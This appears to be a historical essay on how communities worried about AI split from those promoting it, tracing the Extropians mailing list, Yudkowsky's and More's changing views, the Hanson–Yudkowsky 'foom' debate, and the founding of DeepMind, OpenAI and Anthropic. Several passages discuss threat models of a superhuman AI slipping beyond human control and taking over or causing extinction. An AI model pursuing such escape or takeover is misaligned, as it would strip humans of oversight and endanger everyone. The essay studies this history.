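# How communities worried about a technology split from communities promoting it: AI, biotechnology and the environmental movement

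## What counts as a split, and how its influence can be judged

Communities that fear a technology and communities that promote it often begin as one. Members of a mailing list, laboratory or conservation club take an early interest in a technology, fall out over its dangers, and end up in separate groups with their own funders and allies in government. This has happened with artificial intelligence (AI), nanotechnology, genetic engineering, research on dangerous viruses and nuclear power. These splits matter for policy partly because a young technology has few experts, so the people who advise officials tend to come from the same small circle, whichever side they are now on.

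Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky came out of such a circle. In the late 1990s both were prominent on the Extropians mailing list, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The extropians were an optimistic, mostly libertarian group of transhumanists that formed around More from 1988. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. On 5 March 1999 More thanked Yudkowsky for backing his reluctance to turn extropian ideas into a fixed doctrine, and two days later Yudkowsky sent him new wording for the definition of "extropy".

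That summer, members of the list argued over whether to build a superhuman intelligence in a machine or to raise human intelligence first. One member called the machine route suicidally reckless. Yudkowsky answered on 23 July that he had used almost the same words about attempts to stop or slow the singularity, the predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make change too fast to foresee. On 1 August he wrote, "I'm trying to accelerate AI." But More preferred the human route, writing that he wanted to become something better rather than make way for it.

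By the end of 2025, Yudkowsky and More had roughly swapped positions. *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), an invitation to hear the two men and two other veterans of the list, described Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt and More as advocating a "proactionary principle" of progress through informed risk-taking. As expected, they disagreed when they met online on 9 January 2026. The recent accounts come from one side. Mindplex's writer calls himself hardline pro-AI, and the Human+ AI Project, which convened the event, argues against Yudkowsky on its page. The messages from 1999 are better evidence, because neither man knew then how the argument would turn out. They support the claim that Yudkowsky reversed his position. More seems to have changed less, since in 1999 he ranked one route above another and doubted how far anyone could influence the pace of either.

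### Communities and splits

A concern-driven community is a group whose main purpose is to prevent harm from a technology, and a technology-boosting community is one whose main purpose is to develop a technology faster or more widely. Both definitions depend on what a group organises to do, and many people belong to both kinds at once. Yudkowsky did in 1999, when he wanted to speed up AI because he expected that a war fought with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would otherwise come first.

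Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, draws the line elsewhere, between an "up wing", which looks to technology to lift every human limit, and a "down wing", which stresses human dependence on complex natural systems. The futurist F.M. Esfandiary put forward the up-wing idea in 1973. Thomas, who sides with the down wing, counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the most influential up-wing thinkers. Yet Bostrom also popularised the "paperclip maximizer", the standard illustration of how an AI might kill everyone without malice. The up/down axis therefore puts many people who worry about AI on the same side as many who want it quickly, which may reflect the hopes they share but hides their disagreement about AI.

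A split is a lasting division over attitudes to risk between groups that once shared members, meeting places or funders. A power company and the people protesting against it have not split, because they never shared any of these. A quarrel that is settled within a year does not count either. The two sides need not be hostile. Vita-More's invitation, for example, described its speakers as "four longtime friends with different views".

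Splits happen in more than one way. A person may change their mind and bring followers along, as Yudkowsky did. An organisation may divide, as OpenAI did when some of its staff left and founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2021. Or a coalition may lose one wing while every organisation in it stays intact, as when some environmentalists came out in favour of nuclear power. Historians can date some of these splits more easily than others. Resignations, board votes and budgets show when an organisation divided. A change of mind leaves essays and emails, which often don't record the turning point, and a coalition can drift apart for a decade before anyone remarks on it.

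### Five ideas about influence

Influence can mean either agenda-setting or policy influence. Agenda-setting is deciding which problems officials and the press treat as needing attention, while policy influence is an effect on a law, budget, rule or official decision. A group can do a great deal to set the agenda without influencing policy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) tries to explain this gap, in which governments take up some proposals but never adopt them.

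The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how problems get on to the agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three separate streams: problems, policies (the solutions that specialists have worked out) and politics (the mood and motives of those in power). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his "policy window" as a fleeting chance to join the three. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem, so a solution often has to exist before the problem becomes prominent. After a reactor accident, for example, campaigners who have already drafted a bill are better placed to use the window than those who have a better idea but no draft.

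Kingdon was not writing about splits, but his account suggests one way they could matter. If a community divides over remedies shortly before a window opens, officials looking for a solution will find two rival ones, or none. But Howlett (2016) warns that analysts cannot simply apply Kingdon's model to the later stages of policymaking, and an open window is a poor guide to what a legislature will finally pass.

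The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked how industries with a secure hold on policy lose it. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they traced eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They coded press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data to see when attention rose and whether policy then changed. They wrote that Americans believed in 1955 that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as sure that it was dangerous.

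Their explanation has two parts, a technology's public image and the venue where decisions about it are made, and each affects the other. While the public is enthusiastic, an industry and friendly officials build an arrangement that keeps everyone else out of the decisions. When the technology's image sours, opponents look for another venue with the power to decide, such as a funding agency, a city council, a court or a ballot. Different venues are open to different descriptions of the same issue, so people who get nowhere with the federal agency that licenses reactors may win over a state legislature. In their 1991 article on nuclear policy, Baumgartner and Jones called such venues "avenues of appeal for the disaffected". They added, in a passage that Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, that a change of venue can bring "dramatic reversals in policy outcomes".

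They also distinguished issues that spread on a "wave of enthusiasm" from those that spread on a "wave of criticism", which is close to the difference between technology-boosting and concern-driven communities. They argued that every policy has competing images but that the public tends to attend to one at a time. In some fields, such as child abuse, nobody can respectably defend the activity, so no rival image develops. A split in a technical community should have the opposite effect, since it gives each image a spokesman who knows the subject. This is an inference from their work, which dealt with established industries, not mailing lists.

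In a 1993 article on the campaign for nuclear disarmament, the sociologist Robert Benford used the term "frame disputes" for quarrels between people who still belong to one movement over what the problem is, who is to blame or what to do. Groups in Austin, Texas, for example, all wanted to freeze the number of nuclear weapons in the 1980s but disagreed about whether to take on the underlying causes of the arms race. The 1999 exchange between More and Yudkowsky was also a frame dispute. Neither ruled out that a superhuman machine might do harm, but they disagreed over what to build. Most frame disputes never become splits, so the interesting cases are those in which the two sides stop meeting or stop asking the same people for money.

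A movement's radicals may help or hurt its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines studied it in the American civil rights movement in a 1984 article and a later book. His *Radical Flank Effects* defines a group as radical to the degree that relevant outsiders think its aims, language or tactics illegitimate. Either side of a split can therefore be the radical one, and a senator may see a group as radical when a student sees it as moderate.

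Haines measured influence by donations. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, lists the outside sources whose gifts he examined, among them churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations and the government. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) summarise his finding that moderate civil rights groups received more support and funding as Black Power grew more militant and riots broke out in the cities. They also cite work on the Texas women's movement, where open conflict let moderates distance themselves from radicals and so appeal to political elites. Both findings contradict the common belief that radicals only embarrass their allies. Gifts are a limited measure, though, because donors in the 1960s had other reasons to give, so later researchers turned to experiments.

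These ideas fit people who want to stop a technology better than people who want to build it. The sociologist David Hess filled part of that gap. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) describes campaigns that press for a technology, usually in alliance with private firms, using wind energy, open-source software and nutritional therapies as cases. Advocates campaign for wind power, for example, and large energy companies then adopt it and redesign it to suit their existing systems. Disputes follow over which design is the true one. Hess's 2007 book, *Alternative pathways in science and industry*, discusses such campaigns alongside "industrial opposition movements" like the one against nuclear energy. Summarizing the book in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess says that movements help to generate technology as well as resist it, and that US movements for sustainability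 or justice tend to win partial victories.

Communities that promote a technology can be full movements, with volunteers, manifestos and factions, even when companies provide some of their funding. If they succeed, they can lose control of the technology, because the firms that adopt it have their own plans for it.

### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to any split: who parted from whom and over what, what triggered it, who set the agenda afterwards, and which law, budget or rule changed.

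It is harder to establish why people split than who they were. Yudkowsky's later reversal, for example, seems to have involved a change in his values as well as in his beliefs about the facts. In his message of 1 August 1999 he wrote, "If I thought that AIs would cause harm, I'd move against them," which on its own suggests that only his beliefs changed later. But in the same message he said that he did not care whether AIs replaced human beings, and that he would oppose anyone who wanted humanity to survive at all costs. Disagreements about the size of a danger, the remedy and what is worth protecting usually occur together, and the participants may not separate them either.

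An account of a split should date the trigger and, where possible, cite a document from the time, because both those who left and those who stayed tend to tell a tidier story of the departure later.

One can judge who set the agenda by whose description of the problem officials and reporters later used. Being quoted often is weaker evidence, since a newspaper may quote a campaigner only to reject his view. Showing influence on policy requires a specific decision, such as a statute, a budget line or a rule that laboratories must obey, and some sign that the community had a hand in it, such as a clause it drafted or an official who came from its ranks. A decision to do nothing can count if someone worked for it.

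Only visible splits get studied. The extropians are easy to write about because their dated messages from 1999 survive in a public archive. A laboratory where two worried researchers quietly changed fields leaves no comparable record, and neither does a club that argued for a year and stayed together. Any set of well-documented cases will therefore overrepresent loud, lasting quarrels among people who wrote a great deal, and it cannot show how often disagreement over a technology leads to a split.

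The other difficulty is that influence is hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. A city council may regulate a laboratory because of a faction's campaign, or because an accident elsewhere had already frightened the voters. Baumgartner and Jones partly addressed this by collecting what they called "reality checks", figures on the underlying problem that they could compare with figures on attention. If attention to a danger climbs while the danger stays level, politics is the more likely cause. The check works for smoking or road accidents, where deaths can be counted, but much less well for harms that have not yet happened, which most of the communities in these cases were arguing about.

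## From one mailing list to opposite views of superhuman AI, 1988 to 2026

The Extropians email list, where Max More and Yudkowsky argued in 1999, belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small non-profit. More, a philosopher from Bristol, had joined a cryonics company in 1986. Cryonics companies freeze the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them. More helped to start the first cryonics organisation in Europe before he moved from Oxford to Los Angeles for a doctorate. The journal *Extropy* first came out in 1988. More and Tom Bell later founded the institute, which opened the list in the 1990s.

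More used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, the opposite of entropy. Extropians expected computing, medicine and nanotechnology to let people live indefinitely, some of them as "uploads", minds copied from brains into computers. *Extropianism*, an overview by an admirer, described the movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. If that is right, the extropians began by opposing the kind of warning that some of them later issued.

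*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) lists Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Hal Finney, a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin, among the prominent members. When Tabarrok read the archive, he was surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and human extinction the members had already had in 1996.

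In September 1998 Hanson tried to keep the list's discussion to the predictions of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the singularity. Vinge reduced his case to two claims, that people would probably create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any before it. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage software that complex. Finney doubted that superhuman minds would be wholly beyond understanding, pointing out that a butterfly knows almost nothing about people but does know to keep away from them.

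Hanson pressed Yudkowsky hardest on his arithmetic. Yudkowsky had supposed that computers double in speed every two years and will one day do the research themselves. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), after which computing speed is theoretically infinite. Hanson replied that the number of people had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He also did not expect that hiring twice as many computer researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

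Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback. He then claimed that, given hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. The singularity, he said, would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed that it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Hanson thought that progress in AI came from many small insights, while Yudkowsky was counting on a few big ones. In this exchange they argued about speed, and neither mentioned danger.

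### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology. His message of 5 August, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gave another member, den Otter, a timetable that started from the first working nanotechnology. Military "goo", self-copying machines built as weapons, would arrive after three months, and he expected there would never be a defence against it. Shields against an accidental outbreak would take a year, a lunar colony two years and uploading four.

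Den Otter thought people could escape into space in time, and that a superintelligence was the worse weapon of the two because it could keep inventing ways around any defence. Yudkowsky replied that it hardly mattered whether something vaporised the Earth or merely toasted it, and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience." He expected "a sharp snap from prehuman to posthuman intelligence", so that, with luck, AI would go straight from being too limited to threaten anyone to being too intelligent for anyone to control. This reassured him, because a general could not misuse a machine that nobody controlled. On the abuse of AI, he conceded, "Maybe I don't worry enough."

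He would not act to stop nanotechnology either. He wrote that sabotage would drive away his allies, invite attacks on AI researchers, and stop only the developers he could influence, who were probably the least bad ones.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) put dates on this fear by guessing when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, perhaps sooner, and put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. On that schedule, nanotechnological weapons would arrive about ten years before the AI that might prevent their use. He thought money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, whereas uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. So he aimed for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

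This was also his answer to people like More, who preferred to improve human minds first. Even if they were right that a mind which started out human would be kinder, he argued, it made no sense for them to obstruct AI, because infighting would make both kinds of singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky," he wrote. His reasoning depended on the order of the dates and the gap between them, and the dates were guesses. He had recently changed his date for nanotechnology from 2012 to an earlier one because of reported breakthroughs and announced investments, although Drexler had predicted 2015 in a 1995 magazine article. The weapons he feared have not appeared.

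Yudkowsky announced the plan, which was about 400 kilobytes long, to the Extropians on 1 January 2000. It covered programming languages, fundraising and survival stations in space in case nanotechnology came first. He estimated that $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years.

He wanted politicians not to interfere, and he hoped to see "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He planned to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if that failed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, he was trying to keep the subject out of every venue where an opponent could get a hearing. At the time, he noted, no group directly opposed what he was doing.

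But over the next ten years he hoped to speed up uses of AI that would stabilize the economy, such as teaching software, and to hold back those that would put large numbers of people out of work.

### The institute and the word "Friendly"

By this time Yudkowsky had started mailing lists of his own. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the launch of his Singularitarian list to 11 March 1999 and the first message on another list, SL4, to 6 February 2000. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", from his scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate comfortably. He set up the earlier list to find people who wanted the singularity soon, at a time when he was not worried about AI, so the separate lists came before the disagreement over risk.

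On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By Friendly AI Yudkowsky meant a superhuman AI designed to remain benevolent. The returns seem to refute the common account that the founders simply wanted to speed up AI and thought of safety later.

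The word "Friendly" on the tax form shows what the founders wanted by about 2001, but not necessarily during the year the form covers, because a charity files its return after the year ends. The institute began accepting donations only on 8 April 2001, once it had its tax exemption, and released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days later.

In the summer of 2000, after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky added a note to his plan saying that he now intended a private team, not an open-source community, to build the AI. He attributed the change to a better understanding of how to build one, not to any danger. By his later recollection, his first doubt came when Brian Atkins was already paying for the institute.

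The common account is roughly right about why Yudkowsky wanted an institute in 2000, but wrong about what the institute stood for from its first full year. Even then, its stated purpose was to create superhuman AI. In July 2001, a month after publishing the finished *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute began work on a programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003. For a few years, it both promoted AI and worried about its dangers.

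Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays in 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he traced it to his teenage belief that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality," which seemed obvious to him because he had built his own code of ethics by thinking hard.

By 1997 he had an argument for the belief, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect which act has the higher expected value. A person should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to find it. If the superintelligence then killed everyone, that would be the right thing to do, unless there was no right thing to do.

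The arithmetic is correct, but the list of cases is incomplete. He had assumed that any reason that could motivate every possible mind would be what people mean by "right". But there may be no such reason. A superintelligence could then want anything, and people would still care very much whether it killed them.

A modest version of that case occurred to Yudkowsky in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). Some people might prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. Atkins was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored his wish to live. Yudkowsky saw this as a small flaw to fix, and began to work out how to program a fallback morality into a machine.

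The patch grew into a book-length document, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It separated the question of how to build a mind from the question of whether building it would benefit the world, and described the design features that benevolence would require. But Yudkowsky later said that in 2001 he still saw Friendliness as something one did to be on the safe side.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dated the real break to about 2002 and credited it to a science-fiction story he never finished, about a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three steer events into a narrow range of outcomes, and that such steering requires no concern for whether the outcome is good. A powerful AI would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, even if that goal was to fill space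 with paperclips. He realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had warned readers that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than AI.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described deciding to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build superhuman AI safely. A reader of the essay found a message from 9 December 2002 in which he wished someone would pay for research into enhancing human intelligence, at $100 million a year or more, the route Max More had preferred in 1999. Yudkowsky stayed with AI because nobody was offering the money and computers kept getting faster.

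These essays are memoirs, and he admits that he can hardly bear to reread his old work and is unsure of the order of events. One reader thought most of the events had happened about a year earlier than he says. The same reader remembered "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, so someone in the circle had been worried before its author was. Documents from 2001 do confirm the middle of the story.

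### Bostrom's risks and More's principle

Bostrom came to worry about catastrophe without a public change of mind. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2002 he published *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under the second half of that definition, freezing technology forever would also count as a catastrophe, so a transhumanist could use the term against both reckless builders and people who wanted to ban building.

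He listed nanotechnological weapons, nuclear war, engineered germs and a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers, and thought it misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence as both, and wanted it early, before advanced nanotechnology, because it would help with the other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had called for the same order.

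More took a different lesson from the same years. The Proactionary Principle came out of an online meeting the Extropy Institute held in 2004. It was directed against the precautionary principle of environmental law and the conservatives who advised the American president on bioethics. More asked decision-makers to count the losses a restriction causes, including missed opportunities, as fully as the harm a technology does. Among competing dangers, he gave priority to immediate ones over distant ones, more certain ones over less certain ones, and irreversible ones over temporary ones.

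His rules conflict when applied to AI. Death from ageing is immediate and certain, while extinction by a machine was distant and uncertain in 2004 but would be irreversible. Anyone applying the principle still has to judge how likely extinction is, and the old friends disagreed about that.

The two sides also fared differently as organisers. In 2006 the Extropy Institute's board closed it, describing its mission as "essentially completed", which left More's side without its meeting place. The Singularity Institute had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area the year before and found a donor in the investor Peter Thiel, who matched up to $100,000 of other people's gifts that winter. It then ran the Singularity Summits, annual conferences that brought the subject to investors and AI researchers. In these years the split affected private funding and vocabulary, but legislators took little notice.

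### The 2008 debate on takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 disagreement in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both wrote. Hanson argued from economic history that machine intelligence might make growth much faster, as farming and industry each had. Many people in many places had shared in those earlier changes, so he expected the next one to involve a great many firms trading parts and ideas. Yudkowsky thought that a single system able to improve its own design could get far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within days. The debate became known by his word for this, "foom".

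The RationalWiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records Hanson's main objection. Hanson accepted that smarter machines might greatly raise growth, and unevenly, but it seemed implausible to him that one system would go in weeks from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed in 2016, after Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hanson compared a general-purpose AI to a nation state, which needs many workers and a constant exchange of ideas, and a program like AlphaGo to a product team inside one firm.

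Yudkowsky had expected a sudden jump in machine intelligence since at least 1998, so that expectation cannot explain his change of attitude. In 1999 he found the jump reassuring, because the machine would be out of human hands before anyone could misuse it. Once he stopped expecting intelligence to bring goodness, the same jump meant that the first machine's goals would determine the outcome and nobody would get a second try. Hanson is calmer because he does not expect any machine to get far ahead. He thinks people could then correct bad goals as they would a faulty product, and rivals and courts could restrain the worst cases.

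The two sides disagreed about values as well as facts. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky denied that his plans for a beneficial superintelligence amounted to declaring total war on the rest of humanity. He called himself strongly individualistic, as an extropian might have in 1995, and wrote that his most painful memories were of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better.

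The two men continued to deal with each other. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published both sides of their argument as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then Hanson was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford.

### The reunion of January 2026

At the online reunion, which Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg also joined, More used Yudkowsky's word "extinction" to argue for building general AI. He said that everyone now alive is going to die of ageing and that a general AI could help to prevent it, so not building one was the greater danger. The account in Mindplex is by a writer who watched the edited video, not the live event.

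Yudkowsky set out his position in his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because companies train systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would count humanity's survival as a success, even if a conventional war followed. In 2000 he had been willing to move his project to China to escape regulation.

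The other speakers preferred the engineers' "Swiss cheese model", in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's gaps. Some hoped to build defences, such as vaccines against engineered germs, or to merge human minds with AI. Yudkowsky was sceptical.

The quarrel over ageing depends on how much delaying AI would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If we assume, generously to More, that AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, about 0.75 per cent of the people alive would die because of a year's delay. Someone who counts only living people should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. More is right if the extra year would not make AI any safer. But if Yudkowsky is right that present methods would almost certainly lead to extinction, even a small chance of finding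 better ones justifies a long wait.

Counting people not yet born greatly changes the trade-off between delay and extinction risk. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. More's argument was about the interests of people alive today, and evidence about AI cannot settle how much future people should count.

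Vita-More offered a description of the group: "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades." She added, "We're not aligned."

### One bundle or several?

Some critics doubt that the division goes very deep. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres argue that these are branches of one ideology, which descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build general AI. They think that people who fear superhuman AI and people who long for it want the same utopia,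 and that both draw attention away from the harms AI causes now.

The history of the list supports much of this. Most of the movements in the acronym drew members from the same few dozen people. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both still wanted superintelligence, even though they had begun to worry about it. The link to eugenics also has some basis, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians in the 1990s.

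A shared origin is weaker evidence of what people want now. As a teenager, Yudkowsky wrote that the strong exist to serve the weak and can do so only "by making others equally strong". A critic may read this as ranking people by intelligence, while an admirer may read it as a wish to abolish that ranking.

Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in the magazine *Asterisk*, also in 2024, that the label hides real opposition between the people it groups together. The reunion included both someone who would bomb data centres to stop superhuman AI and someone who thinks that failing to build it would condemn everyone alive to death. An official who treated them as one lobby would misjudge how each would respond to any bill on the subject. The acronym describes the groups' shared origins fairly well, but it doesn't show where people stand on superhuman AI, the question that the extropians' heirs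 care about most.

Brennan's objection does not refute the charge that both sides distract from present harms, because two opponents can draw attention away from a third party simply by arguing with each other. The charge is about who sets the agenda, so it can be checked by looking at whose description of the problem officials and reporters adopted once the argument moved beyond the mailing lists.

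## Worried founders who built AI companies, 2006 to 2026

The argument about superhuman AI spread beyond the mailing lists through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books had popularized the singularity, started with Yudkowsky and Thiel in 2006. The first summit met at Stanford University. More and Bostrom spoke there, as did Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written a book against the genetic engineering of children. Some of the summit's speakers later took opposite sides. Christopher Olah, who spoke in 2012, co-founded Anthropic. McKibben and the psychologist Steven Pinker, another 2012 speaker, signed the November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

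Yudkowsky's institute ran the summits until 2012. That December it sold the conference and the name "Singularity Institute" to the enthusiasts at Singularity University, a California company that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives about fast-moving technologies. The people who worried about AI kept the institute as a small research group, which began calling itself MIRI the next month.

DeepMind came out of the same circle. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher, both spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they founded the company in London with Mustafa Suleyman. According to the reporter Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Yudkowsky no longer thought he was ready to build superhuman AI himself, but he was helping people who intended to. They too were worried about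 the technology, and in 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

### The argument that someone else will get there first

Legg had already argued against waiting, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about deciding to stop. Legg had just written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving friendliness first and only then building a powerful AI, and thought that anyone who worked in that order, without a concrete design to study, would miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so cautious groups were unlikely to be first. In his view, Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and if it came second, its work would probably have no effect on the future. Legg wanted to "maximise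 the safety of the first powerful AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

Yudkowsky had expected the objection. He wrote that AI researchers can easily imagine reading in the newspaper that a rival has beaten them, but the thought that their own mistake might kill six billion people does not feel as real to them. In his view, even the best available project would not save anyone if it was not good enough. In reply to Legg, he wrote that friendliness could not be added to a finished machine: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

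Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that beating a rival matters only if your own machine would turn out better than theirs. Legg said he would prefer a first machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Nesov partly agreed. He thought a builder should switch on a design with a one per cent chance of working if doom were otherwise nearly certain, but only if the builder knew it had that chance and was not just hoping.

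Simple arithmetic shows where they differed. Suppose a rival's machine would turn out well with probability *r*, a worried newcomer's with probability *s*, and the newcomer has a chance *p* of finishing first. If the newcomer stays out, the chance of a good outcome is *r*. If it joins, the chance is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*, an improvement of *p*(*s* − *r*). But another competitor may speed up the race, and if that lowers every project's chances by *d*, the net gain is *p*(*s* − *r*) − *d*. For example, if the rivals have a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome, the newcomer has a 60 per cent chance, and the newcomer has one chance in five of finishing first, joining adds two percentage points. If the faster race lowered every project's chances by three points, joining would make a good outcome one point less likely overall.

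Legg expected *s* to be well above *r*. Nesov thought both were close to zero for anyone without a solution, in which case finishing first gains nothing. Neither said much about *d*. Carl Shulman, also in the comments, wrote that the argument for beating a more reckless rival was "not wrong" but was easy to use in a biased way, and that arms races were nasty. Founders have a motive to overestimate how careful they are and underestimate how much they make others hurry.

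Over the next fifteen years, new groups of worried founders applied Legg's argument to the companies that earlier ones had built.

### Google as the careless rival

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to stop the sale. He also quarrelled with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at a birthday party. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page thought digital life was a natural and desirable next step in evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with human beings. In 1999, Yudkowsky had held a view much like Page's.

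In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Legg had made the same argument, but in Altman's version the careless rival was Google, which now owned Legg's company. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit laboratory chaired by Altman and Musk.

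OpenAI's founders saw that they might be adding to a race. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Musk left the board the same year, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In March 2023 Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months.

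### The departures of 2021 and the board crisis of 2023

Seven OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety movement, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

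Other worried people stayed close to OpenAI and tried to govern it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021. The seats carried formal power because the non-profit's board, unlike the investors, could dismiss the chief executive.

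On 17 November 2023 the board used that power. Toner, two other outside directors and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

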